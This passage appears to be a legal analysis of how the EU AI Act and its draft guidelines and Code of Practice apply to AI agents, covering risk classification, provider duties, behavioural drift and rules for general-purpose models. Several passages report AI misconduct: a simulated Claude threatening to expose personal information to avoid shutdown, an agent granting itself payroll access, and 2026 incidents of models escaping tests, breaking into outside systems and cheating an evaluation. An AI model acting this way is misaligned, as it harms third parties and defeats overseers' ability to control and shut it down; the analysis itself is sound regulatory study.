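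This makes the purpose test more realistic, because an authority has to examine how the agents work together, not just three separate product descriptions. Looking only at tools would be misleading here, because the invitation agent is the only one that sends anything to the outside world, but the matching agent has the most influence on an applicant's chances.

However, it also means the intake agent's risk class depends on how its output is used, which its provider may not know before the sale. If the software company sells all three agents as a package for recruitment, it is the provider of the whole. If the retailer buys them from three companies and links them itself, paragraph 75 still makes the combination high-risk but does not specify its provider. The retailer is the most plausible provider, since it assembled the system and chose its purpose. The European Commission is preparing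 separate guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain, which should address such cases.

Classification is also difficult when nobody links the agents in advance. A general assistant asked to "help me fill the sales job" might divide the work and pass the parts to other agents. Paragraph 75 applies only if the linked actions serve an *intended* high-risk purpose. The recruiter had such a purpose, but the provider of the assistant may have excluded it, and the providers of the other agents may never have considered it. The combined system exists for perhaps ten minutes, which fits poorly with a law that calls for someone to assess a system before putting it into service.

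### Responses to the consultation

The day after the consultation closed, Borak (2026) reported in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* that business groups had warned that the draft left legal uncertainties and could classify too many systems, including general-purpose AI, as high-risk.

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association for companies that sell software to other businesses, makes one of the more detailed objections in its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026). BSA asks the Commission to revise paragraphs 11, 12 and 90, which it says "effectively eliminate" the category of general-purpose AI systems. It wants a system to stay outside the high-risk class if its provider presents it as general-purpose and clearly not as designed for a particular high-risk use. It also wants examples of contract terms and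 documentation that would be enough to exclude high-risk uses.

The claim about eliminating a category goes too far. The Act defines a general-purpose AI system by its ability to serve a variety of purposes, and an assistant keeps that ability when its provider rules out a few of them. The request for examples is much stronger, because a provider willing to exclude high-risk uses currently has to guess how often, how prominently and in how much detail it must do so.

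BSA also argues that any customer who uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose has modified its intended purpose and should be responsible as its provider. It says the original provider may be unable to control or even see such uses. This is true of some products, and it is a fair reason not to hold a provider responsible for every misuse. But it is a weak defence for a provider whose advertisement showed a recruiter how to shortlist candidates with the product. A customer who does the same is using the product as advertised, and it is difficult to see how that modifies its intended purpose.

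Small developers are less hostile to paragraph 12. The Association for Competitive Technology (ACT), which represents them, asks the Commission in its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) to confirm that classification follows the stated purpose and not the theoretical capabilities of an underlying model. The typical member it has in mind builds a narrow product on a large company's model. Paragraph 12 already appears to protect that member if the product's materials state clear limits, so ACT mainly wants reassurance and practical guidance on documenting the limits. It also wants examples showing that ordinary configuration or fine-tuning (further training of a model for a particular task) does not unexpectedly turn a customer into a provider.

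According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*, the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a civil society organisation, wants the Commission to state that a system which materially influences a decision cannot be exempt, even if it appears to meet one of the four grounds for exemption. The Centre criticises examples in the draft that seem to let human oversight remove a system from the high-risk class. It is concerned about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output when the decision is formally theirs. It also asks for guidance on when deployers take on a provider's responsibilities, one of the few points on which it agrees with both trade associations.

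These proposals would treat the matching agent very differently. BSA wants a system to count as performing a narrow procedural task if it only checks whether applicants have the required experience, provided that a recruiter sets the criteria beforehand and reviews the results afterwards. This is reasonable for a forklift licence, which an applicant either has or does not have. But if the criterion is "three years of relevant sales experience", the agent has to decide whether work at a market stall or a call centre counts, and it does so for four hundred people. A recruiter is unlikely to check all of those judgements closely, so the Centre's concern seems justified for this kind of criterion.

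BSA is also "very concerned" that a component could lose its exemption when someone builds it into a larger high-risk system, because this would treat the component's developer as the developer of the whole system. The Commission does not say that in paragraph 75, which is about how the combination is classified. But it does not rule it out, and the broad wording of paragraph 90 makes the fear understandable. The Commission could remove most of the problem by confirming that the supplier of a separately sold component does not become responsible for a combination it neither assembled nor promoted.

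Uuk reports that in November 2026 the AI Act Advisory Forum, a body of outside representatives that advises the Commission, discussed AI agents as a possible topic for its work.

### Faroldi's case against intended purpose

In *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation*, Faroldi (2026) rejects the assumption behind all of these responses, that a better definition of purpose would solve the problem. Faroldi directs a research centre on reasoning and AI at the University of Pavia and took part in a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Faroldi argues that product risk assessment needs three things that a sufficiently general agent lacks: a stable intended purpose, a bounded set of foreseeable misuses, and harms whose probability and severity someone can estimate. In Faroldi's view these failures are conceptual, so more testing or better data would not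 fix them.

Faroldi presents a dilemma about how a provider should describe an agent's purpose. An agent is valuable because it does whatever the user needs, so "helping users" is an accurate description but far too broad to reveal any particular risk. Naming a specific purpose would allow a risk assessment but would misdescribe the agent.

Paragraph 12, which Faroldi does not discuss, offers a partial solution. The Commission does not need a specific purpose if it only has to decide whether a system is high-risk. It can attach a legal consequence to the breadth of the system's purpose, and let the provider avoid that consequence by stating what the agent is not for. For example, "any office task except evaluating applicants or staff" is an accurate and informative description. Providers can describe an agent this way because Annex III is a finite list, even though the list of things an agent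 might usefully do is not.

The dilemma continues after an any-task assistant is classified as high-risk, because Article 9 of the Act then requires its provider to identify the risks arising from its intended purpose and from foreseeable misuse. If the purpose covers exams, loans, asylum applications and many other tasks, it is hard to say where this analysis would end. In practice, paragraph 12 therefore puts pressure on providers to restrict their agents. Faroldi's brief describes restricting agents to narrow contexts as one of the two options open to regulators, but there it means confining where an agent operates, for example to an isolated development environment, whereas under paragraph 12 a restriction in the manual is enough.

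The argument about misuse is more damaging. A manufacturer can list the few ways to misuse a coffee machine, but an agent can combine actions in ways its developer never anticipated, including some it finds for itself. Faroldi cites a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, which Gardhouse and colleagues describe in more detail. In a simulated company, the model Claude had a broad goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness, and access to internal e-mail. It learned from the e-mails that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal unrelated personal information unless they cancelled the plan.

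This happened in a simulation designed by the researchers, so it does not show how often agents do such things at work. But it shows a gap in the Act's definition of foreseeable misuse, because no person misused the agent and no other system prompted it. Paragraph 12 would not have helped either, because a threat in an e-mail is not a use listed in Annex III.

A less dramatic case could occur with configuration A. A manager asks it to prepare a meeting about staffing costs at one of the shops. The agent finds the annual appraisals among the documents it can read and adds a list ranking employees by how easily the shop could do without them. The provider had excluded evaluating staff, and the manager had not asked for it. There is no good answer to whether the provider or the user set the purpose here, because the agent arrived at this use while carrying out a vague request. The Commission's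 approach depends on somebody having intended the use.

Faroldi's claim about probability is that an agent can change the risk it poses while it works. By sending a message, altering a file or starting a transaction, it changes the situation in which later harm may occur. For example, if Configuration D gives itself access to the payroll to finish a routine repair, the possible damage is greater on Tuesday than it was on Monday, although nobody has changed the product. Paragraph 12 avoids this difficulty because classification requires no estimate of probability, but this also means that the Commission's rule cannot reflect this increase.

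Faroldi probably overstates how open-ended agents are. The brief says a coding agent's possible behaviours approach "whatever is computable". That may describe the model's potential output, but the agent a company installs has set accounts, permissions and spending limits. Configuration A cannot erase a server, however inventive its plan is, because it has no means of doing so. Faroldi accepts that a revised form of conventional risk assessment can work for agents in sufficiently closed environments. The disagreement is then about how many commercial agents operate in such environments, which is partly an empirical question. Faroldi's first recommendation is that the EU's AI Office commission a study to test the Act's risk-management duties on agents already on the market.

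For agents too general for this, Faroldi proposes rules addressed to the agents themselves. People have no intended purpose, and the law governs them through obligations that they can understand and treat as reasons to act. Developers would have to build agents that respond to legal rules in a similar way. The brief acknowledges a serious obstacle, since observers cannot reliably tell whether an agent accepts a rule or only complies outwardly. A market surveillance authority can read a manual today and may be able to inspect a payment limit, but it has no comparable way to verify that an agent accepts the law.

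## When tools are added or behaviour changes after release

Suppose the retailer has used configuration A for a year to find appointments and information in documents. It then gives A access to the applicant files and asks it to rank the candidates for a sales job. The retailer has turned A into configuration C, even though the model is the same and the software company has released nothing new. The AI Act's rules on changes after release determine who is now responsible for C.

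### How a deployer becomes a provider

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* lists three ways a deployer, or any other company in the supply chain, can become the provider of a high-risk system. It can put its own name on a high-risk system, make a substantial modification to one, or change the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The retailer changed A's purpose when it asked for the ranking, so it is C's provider as well as its deployer. Once Article 25 applies to Annex III uses, on 2 December 2027, a retailer that does this must manage C's risks, write technical documentation and carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the high-risk requirements.

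The new purpose matters here, not the new connection. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) makes this point about a company that builds a recruitment tool on a general-purpose system without changing it technically. Connecting the same files only to arrange interviews would probably not have made A high-risk.

It is less clear how much use amounts to a new purpose. Schnurr describes a company that gives all its employees a general assistant. HR staff use it to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills and degrees systematically, but they still rank the candidates themselves. At a university, lecturers use such an assistant to write exam questions and model answers, then mark the exams by hand. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers. The paper belongs to a series supported by companies including Microsoft and Apple,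 which sell such assistants, but the concern is reasonable. A single recruiter who pastes CVs into A against company policy has misused it, and it would be harsh to make the retailer a provider for that. If recruiters do it every week and their manager relies on the results, the retailer has in practice adopted the new purpose, even if nobody wrote it down.

If the software company's brochure had advertised A for any office task, A would be high-risk from the start under the Commission's draft guidelines. The software company would then already have the provider's duties, and the retailer would remain a deployer.

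### What the first provider has to share

Once the retailer becomes C's provider, the software company is no longer the provider of C, though it is still the provider of A for its other customers. Under Article 25(2), the company must cooperate closely with the retailer. Under the 2026 amendment, this cooperation includes, where relevant, technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access, for example for testing. For C, this might mean a description of how the agent processes long documents, a warning that it often misreads scanned CVs, and a test account in which the retailer can run old job applications.

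Even if the software company cooperated fully, it probably has no test results on whether A treats men and women equally, because it never intended A to rank people. The retailer would have to produce them.

The company does not have to give this help if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A good argument for this opt-out is that a company selling a calendar assistant should not have to open its documentation to every customer that decides to use the assistant for recruitment. The retailer can instead buy a product intended for ranking applicants. But opting out takes the company almost no effort, and Schnurr notes that the Act does not specify what form the statement should take or whether the company must back it with technical safeguards. If the company could easily make A decline requests to rank applicants, a sentence in the manual seems a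 weak reason to excuse it from helping.

Article 25(4) complicates this. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each supplier of the systems, models, tools and services it uses, setting out the information and assistance the provider needs to comply. Article 25(4) has no opt-out, so, as Schnurr points out, it is unclear whether a company that has ruled out high-risk changes under Article 25(2) might still owe assistance as a supplier. On a literal reading, the software company supplies an AI system that the retailer uses in C, so it would owe assistance. But that reading would remove much of the opt-out's effect, which the legislature can hardly have intended. The answer matters more now because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended Article 25, also made breaches of Article 25(2) and 25(4) punishable by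 fines.

Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt from Article 25(4), unless they supply a general-purpose model. If the retailer connects C to such a tool to extract text from CVs, it has no right under Article 25(4) to learn about the tool's weaknesses.

According to Schnurr, the Act does not appear to require the retailer to tell the software company that it has changed A's purpose. The company may be unable to see how its customers use the agent, so it could keep sending updates without knowing that the retailer now uses it to select staff.

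### New powers without a listed purpose

The retailer could instead have given A the right to pay invoices, turning it into B, or administrator rights, turning it into D. Either change would greatly increase the direct damage the agent can do, but neither would give it an Annex III purpose. Article 25(1) would therefore not apply, and the software company would remain the provider and the retailer the deployer.

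The rule on substantial modification does not cover A, because under Article 25(1) it applies only to systems that are already high-risk. Schnurr observes that general-purpose systems outside the high-risk class have no initial conformity assessment against which to compare a change, and the same is true of A. An administrator could therefore turn A into D in a settings menu without anyone having to reassess it under the high-risk rules.

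New tools do matter for C. Suppose the retailer lets C e-mail a rejection to every applicant below fiftieth place. C's purpose is still recruitment, but the recruiter no longer sees the ranking before it affects the applicants, so the provider's original arrangements for human oversight may not work. Schnurr lists adding external tools among the changes that can alter a high-risk system's risk profile. If C's provider had not planned for the e-mail tool, adding it would probably be a substantial modification. Adding the same tool to A would not be. Under the Act, therefore, tools added after release matter only if the system is high-risk for another reason.

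### Substantial modification of a high-risk system

Under Article 3(23), a change after release is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The modified system counts as a new one and needs a new conformity assessment. Under the *Blue Guide*, the Commission's general guidance on EU product law, there is no need to repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect.

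Now suppose the software company sells C as a finished product for ranking applicants for sales jobs, so the company is C's provider from the start. Most of the changes in this table come from Schnurr's similar example of a retailer that buys recruitment software.

| Change to C | Who makes it | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Adding appraisals, attendance records and video analysis to choose staff for promotion | Retailer | Substantial; the retailer becomes the provider |
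| Sending rejections without review | Retailer | Substantial unless the provider planned for it |
| Ranking applicants for every job, not only sales jobs | Retailer | Unclear: the same kind of use, but more people and different skills |
| Lowering the shortlist cut-off in the settings | Retailer | Not substantial if the provider assessed that range of settings |
| Replacing the underlying model | Software company | Depends on the first assessment; the company remains the provider |

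Because the result so often depends on what the provider foresaw, the provider has an incentive to cover many possible changes in its first assessment. For example, it can name twenty tools, test C with each and let customers switch them on later. Schnurr calls the breadth of this assessment a strategic choice, because it determines who has to do the reassessment. The incentive seems good as long as the provider tests what it lists. An entry such as "further tools as required" should not count, since nobody can assess the risk of a tool without knowing what it does.

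Schnurr wants the EU AI Office's forthcoming guidelines to list changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications, as existing guidance on medical software does. Schnurr also suggests periodic checks on whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification. Such checks would suit agents well, because a provider that adds one minor tool a fortnight might never make a change that looks substantial, yet after two years C could have fifty tools that nobody has assessed together. Schnurr acknowledges that the checks would add to providers' compliance work.

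### Changes that nobody decided to make

Article 25 is easiest to apply when a company deliberately changes a system, but an agent's behaviour can also change while it works or because of something outside it.

Suppose the provider gave C a browser for looking up unfamiliar job titles, and C starts using it to read applicants' social media profiles. Nannini and colleagues say that an agent's choice of a tool from a documented list is not a modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented that choice, but they consider an unforeseen use of a tool much harder to classify. Article 25(1)(b) applies to a company that makes a modification. Neither company made this one, so the existing provider would remain responsible for C. If A starts ranking staff without anyone asking, however, no provider already has high-risk duties for it. Schnurr considers the rule on changed purposes poorly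 suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour.

An agent's memory can have a similar effect. C might keep notes on which applicants the recruiter invited, and after fifty vacancies those notes could lead it to favour similar applicants, even though nobody has altered its model, tools or settings. Article 43(4) allows for systems that continue to learn after release if the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them. The software company can foresee that C will keep notes, but not what it will learn from a particular recruiter's decisions. The company could limit the problem by deleting the notes after each vacancy.

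If the software company replaces C's model with a newer version, it has clearly changed the system, but the effect may be hard to judge. A model that is more accurate on average can still be worse at reading CVs from career changers. The model's developer might also change the model without renaming it, and the software company might notice only when the rankings look different.

Changes in an outside service are harder still to fit into the definition. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital that links AI systems from several suppliers. One system estimates each patient's risk before an operation, and another uses the estimate to decide when to alert ward staff afterwards. In a planned update, the first supplier recalibrates its system on newer data, which makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. But the alert system may perform worse, because its supplier tested it with the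 old estimates. The update is probably not a substantial modification of the first system, and the second system itself has not changed.

The same could happen to C if the retailer's recruitment database began to supply short summaries instead of full CVs. Article 3(23) refers to a change to an AI system, so a change to a database the system reads may not count. The written agreement under Article 25(4) could at least require the database supplier to announce such changes in advance.

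### Whether drifting agents can comply

Behavioural drift is a gradual change in an agent's behaviour during use. Nannini and colleagues conclude that providers cannot currently place high-risk agents with untraceable drift on the EU market. They argue that a provider assesses a system for a certain range of behaviour. If the provider cannot detect a change in behaviour, it cannot know whether the system is still within that range or whether a substantial modification has taken place. It therefore cannot show that the system meets the requirements on accuracy, robustness, human oversight, logging and monitoring.

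Drift is hard to detect because a language model can give different answers to the same question. If C puts an applicant third on Monday and seventh on Tuesday, the change may be ordinary variation. To find out, the provider would have to run the application several times through both Monday's and Tuesday's versions of C, each with that day's memory, tools and rules. Nannini and colleagues therefore want providers to save versions of all three at set intervals, compare the agent's behaviour with the assessed baseline, and reassess the agent when the difference exceeds a threshold.

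The conclusion follows for agents whose drift cannot be traced. A provider that cannot find out whether its recruitment agent has started to reject older applicants can hardly claim to be monitoring it. It is unclear how many agents this covers. The main text presents saved versions and continuous monitoring as a minimum for compliance, which suggests that a careful provider can comply. But according to a footnote, the methods needed to demonstrate conformity for drift in systems of several agents have not yet been published. If so, saving versions would not be enough for those systems, and the conclusion would apply even to careful providers.

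The argument also gives too little weight to preventing drift. Suppose C uses a fixed version of its model, can read only the applicant files and loses its memory after each vacancy. Little about C could then drift, although the provider would still have to test whether the rankings are fair and check whether the applications themselves have changed. C would be less adaptable, but a company that wants consistent treatment of applicants may prefer that. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, which a provider can try to achieve by restricting the system as well as by observing it.

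Nannini and colleagues call their conclusion "the current legal position". That is premature, since the high-risk requirements do not apply yet.

### Systems already on the market

Whether the retailer has any of these duties could depend on when it turns A into C, because Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems released before the requirements begin to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The cut-off for Annex III uses is now 2 December 2027, although the draft guidelines still give the original date, 2 August 2026.

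According to a recital in the amending act, a single unit is enough. If the software company lawfully sells one copy of C in November 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model to private companies without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design stays the same. The retailer would probably benefit too if it turned A into C for its own use that November, because it would have put a high-risk system into service before the deadline. If it waited until January 2028, it would take on the provider's duties immediately. A's earlier release would not help, because A was not a high-risk system.

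Adding a tool ends the exemption if it counts as a significant design change. According to a recital in the original Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon, that term is equivalent in substance to "substantial modification". But a substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee in the initial conformity assessment, and a system released before the deadline may never have had such an assessment. Without one, an authority would need another baseline, such as the technical documentation from before December 2027.

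With such a baseline, a tool's effect should matter more than whether it is new. Letting C send rejections without review would probably be a significant change, because it removes a person's chance to correct a mistake, but adding a tool that books interview rooms probably would not. Authorities should not too readily accept that the design has stayed the same if a provider builds a general connector into C before the deadline and leaves customers to add tools later. Even if the connector's code is unchanged, an agent that can reject applicants works differently from one that can only rank them.

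The exemption sensibly spares companies from rebuilding or withdrawing products they released lawfully. For agents, however, it gives providers an incentive to release a version early and then avoid major changes, even ones that would make the product safer.

### Bounded products and continuing duties

These difficulties support Gardhouse and colleagues' argument that the Act depends on AI systems having clear boundaries and stable risk. They also say it assumes distinct roles for makers and users. The retailer's agent fits these assumptions poorly. Its boundaries and risk change whenever someone adds a tool, and the retailer can go from deployer to provider within a day.

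In one experiment, Anthropic had Claude run a small office shop. In a second round, with better models and oversight tools, Claude did much better in Anthropic's own offices. At the Wall Street Journal, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. This is only one experiment, and a shop is not a high-risk system, but it illustrates why a good result in one workplace may be weak evidence of how a system will perform in another.

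Nannini and colleagues find a similar assumption in EU product law. Under the *Blue Guide*, the assessment of a software change depends on whether it alters the product's functions in a way the original risk assessment did not anticipate, whether it creates a new hazard or more risk, and whether someone then makes the changed product available or puts it into service. This works for an update that a manufacturer sends out on a particular day, but if C's notes slowly change its rankings in the same office, the change has no specific date.

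Article 9 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage the system's risks continuously throughout its life, and Article 72 requires the provider to monitor it after release. The Act therefore does not rely on a single assessment. If C begins to favour applicants from one town, its provider has to look for the problem and deal with it, even if nobody can say when the change began or whether it was a substantial modification.

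Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, argue that other duties depend on a fixed point in time. The rules on data, for instance, presuppose a finite dataset that the provider can check before release, but an agent keeps taking in new information. The Act also requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights. They describe this as a periodic exercise and note that it does not cover recruitment by private employers, so the retailer would not have to do it for C.

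The reply is convincing for much of what the Act requires of high-risk systems, but not for how the Act selects those systems. Articles 9 and 72 apply only to systems that are already high-risk, so they would not require anyone to monitor A as it gained payment rights and then administrator rights. The criticism therefore still holds for B and D.

Monitoring C also requires the two companies to cooperate. If the software company is C's provider, it has to monitor C, but the retailer controls which folders C can read and which tools it can use. The provider needs to know about changes to these permissions, ideally before they take effect. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The template could list the changes a provider should ask its customers to report.

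## What the AI Act asks of the general-purpose models inside agents

Article 6 leaves configurations B and D outside the high-risk class, but the AI Act also imposes strict duties based on what a model can do. The developer of a sufficiently capable general-purpose model must assess and reduce certain large-scale risks, whatever its customers use the model for. In the example, these duties fall on the company that made the model inside the office agent, not on the software company or the retailer.

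### Which models have systemic risk

The strictest rules for models apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact.

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", as measured by benchmarks and other technical methods. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations by a computer). Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal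 Edge, 2025) explains that a developer can contest the presumption with evidence about the model's capabilities.

The Commission can also designate a model that it finds equivalent in capabilities or impact. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. An alert needs the approval of a simple majority of the panel, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists the criteria for designation, including the model's size, its training data and the kinds of input and output it handles. Point (e) covers benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, including "its level of autonomy and scalability, the tools it has access to".

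So the Act does treat tools as a reason for stricter rules on models, though not on systems. The European Commission says that a model's autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation. Suppose a developer trains a fairly small model, well below the compute threshold, to operate a browser and a command line for hours at a time. It may write worse essays than the largest models but match them as an agent. Point (e) gives the Commission a reason to designate it. The criterion matters much less for a model above the threshold, because the law already presumes it belongs in the class.

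The wording is slightly odd, since a model has no tools until someone connects them. Some developers supply tools such as web search with their models, and it seems natural to count those, but it is less clear whether to count the payment service that the software company connected to B. If every tool that a customer might connect counted, the criterion would hardly distinguish one model from another. It would be more useful to consider which tools the developer supplies and how well the model works with the kinds that customers usually add. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act calls for an overall assessment of all the criteria, so access to a particular tool is not decisive by itself.

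These criteria may become more important as the compute threshold becomes a worse guide to systemic risk. Independent experts led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for general-purpose models. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. In a statement published with the chapter, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to consider capability-based thresholds as well.

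### The Code of Practice on agents

The Code, which the Commission released on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code.

The chapter applies to providers of models, not providers of AI systems. But its preamble says a model's effects depend on the software around it, so developers should account for that software as far as they can reasonably foresee it. The chapter lists possible sources of systemic risk, many of which concern agents.

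| Kind of source | Examples relevant to agents |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Operating autonomously, planning over long periods, using tools (including a whole computer), evading human oversight |
| Propensities | Ignoring legal duties, resisting changes to its goals, colluding with other AI systems |
| Affordances and context | Access to tools or critical infrastructure, the level of human oversight, interactions with other AI systems |

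An affordance is something a model's configuration or surroundings allow it to do. Human oversight is therefore relevant to risk under the Code, whereas an approval button makes no difference under Article 6. The Code also treats harm that is hard or impossible to reverse as a factor contributing to systemic risk.

Developers must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. They must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to fundamental rights.

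The most important testing rule for agents, in Appendix 3.2, requires developers to test a model in conditions that match its expected use, for example with equivalent tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model carry out a task over many steps). If customers use the model to administer servers, the developer could give it a command line on an isolated copy of a company network, ask it to repair a failed backup and check whether it also gives itself access to the payroll. A test in which the model only answers questions about servers is not enough. The developer must also try to draw out as much of the model's ability as a capable attacker could, and must reduce the chance that the model deliberately performs badly because it is being tested.

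These conditions should take into account any integration that the developer plans or considers for the model, and any current use of similar models that the developer knows about and cannot rule out for its own. Independent evaluators normally have to test the model as well, unless it is similarly safe to one the developer has already assessed or the developer searches properly and finds nobody qualified. The Commission is also seeking expertise of its own. A recent call for tenders from its AI Office, which supervises these models, includes work on evaluating the safety and security of agents.

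The Code is less specific about safeguards. Measure 5.1 requires them to be appropriate and to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, but only gives examples, such as filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, or giving vetted users access first. One example directly concerns agents and covers techniques for "safe ecosystems of AI agents", such as ways to identify models, special communication protocols and incident-monitoring tools. The chapter does not specifically require a payment limit for B or a confirmation before D deletes a database. Safeguards of that kind mostly belong to the system around the model.

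Appendix 4.4 lists sandboxes, isolated environments that a model should not be able to escape. Their stated aim is to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out of the developer's control. A sandbox could do this and still let an agent reach a third party's server, so a developer that followed only this provision might protect its own property better than other people's. The wider duty to keep the risks of cyberattack and loss of control acceptable should also cover third parties.

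The Code is in one respect stricter than the rules for systems about changes after release. A developer must update its safety report to the AI Office if it has reason to believe that a change has materially undermined its case for considering the risks acceptable, and the Code lists "access to additional tools" as an example of such a change. If the developer makes such a change deliberately and releases it to customers, it must finish a new assessment before the release. Giving every customer's agent the ability to operate a computer could therefore require a reassessment. If only the retailer expands its agent's permissions, turning A into D, the model's developer will probably never know.

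### What the model's developer does not know

A and D run on the same model, so the developer's classification, tests and report are identical for both. Good testing with administrator tools could still make D safer, because the developer may find that the model often deletes the wrong files and train it to be more careful. But the developer cannot know from its tests that one retailer has given its agent access to the payroll. The Code allows for this limit by requiring developers to document how others have built the model into AI systems only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information".

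A developer that runs its model on its own servers could know more than this suggests. Each request normally includes a list of the agent's tools, so the developer could see that D has a command line and A does not. Anthropic's analysis of nearly a million tool calls shows that a developer can study such data on a large scale. However, the developer can learn little from a tool's description about what the tool is permitted to do. A tool for running commands may look the same whether it can restart a single backup or erase every server, and B's payment tool may look the same whether the payment service rejects amounts above €10,000 or above €100. If the software company downloads a model and runs it on its own machines, the model's developer does not even receive the list of tools.

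Better information would not be enough either, because the duties concern systemic risks. Under the Act's definition, as the Code sets it out, such a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. If D erases one retailer's database, the loss is serious for the retailer and its staff but unlikely to meet that definition, since a much weaker model could do the same. The developer might still have to report the event. For serious harm to property, the Code gives it 15 days after learning of its model's involvement.

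This route is more promising for Configuration C. One shop's unfair ranking is hardly a systemic risk, but if thousands of employers use the same model, the same bias could repeatedly keep the same applicants from getting jobs. The developer might see this pattern even though no single employer would, and the Code lists discriminatory bias among the sources of risk. However, it is not one of the four risks that developers must always examine, so this route depends heavily on whether the developer identifies it.

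Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act itself pays relatively little attention to misuse, but they credit the Code with extensive measures against it. The model rules can make D less likely to misuse its administrator rights, but they don't require anyone to ask whether D needs those rights.

### Agents that left their tests in 2026

Several agents caused incidents in 2026 before any customer was involved. In May, OpenAI models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Soares writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) that the Commission has acknowledged OpenAI did not submit the report the Act required.

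In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left another test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that they did this to cheat on the evaluation they were taking. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test and had treated this access as part of the exercise.

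The companies were using these agents to find out what the models could do, not to rank applicants, mark exams or do anything else in Annex III. If a provider sold an agent for that purpose, Article 6 would put it in the same class as a calendar assistant. Even a complete and honest description of the purpose could omit any sign that the agent might break into another company.

Even if Annex III had listed hacking, the high-risk rules would probably not have covered an internal test, because they apply to systems that a provider puts on the market or into service. The legislature assigned this kind of danger to the rules for models. A list of tools would also have had a weakness here, because OpenAI's models reached the internet from an environment designed to keep them off it.

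The incidents are also weak evidence of how often an ordinary office agent would do such things, since some of these tests measured hacking ability. But they do show that agents can harm outsiders before release, so it matters whether the model rules apply at that stage.

### Whether the rules cover models in testing

After Anthropic's chief executive called in September for slower development of advanced AI, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards. The Commission told Soares that developers must assess and mitigate systemic risks, including loss of control, from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* describes the Commission's earlier guidelines similarly.

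The main difficulty is that the EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, in Article 3(63), leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes in its *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* that Article 2(8) also puts these models outside the Act's scope. Article 2(8) doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose to gather data, and an accidental escape hardly fits that definition. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher quoted by Soares, sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models, because the Act is product legislation built around concepts such as placing on the market.

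Other provisions support the Commission. Article 52 requires developers to notify it as soon as they know that a model will meet the systemic-risk condition, which may be long before release. Under recital 97, purely internal use of a model can be exempt, but models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The Commission's *General FAQ* also interprets "placing on the market" to include internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others. A developer would struggle to argue that tests it must run before selling a model are not essential, though it could reply that nobody has yet received the product.

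The Commission's reading is most convincing for a model that the developer later sells, because a duty to assess risks before release would mean little if everything before release were exempt. It is weaker for an experimental model that never leaves the laboratory. According to Stan, one of the two models that entered Hugging Face was OpenAI's flagship. If a model was already on sale when it escaped, the research exemption would be a poor defence.

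Even if the duties apply, the remedies are poorly suited to such cases. The AI Office can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which achieves little if the model was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin whom Soares interviewed, points out that a developer can also say it has shut the model down and now uses another. Pandit suggests that regulators clarify which safeguards they could require, possibly including restrictions on internet access until the developer has solved the safety problems. Such a restriction would limit what the model is permitted to do, and it would have addressed these incidents more directly than a recall.

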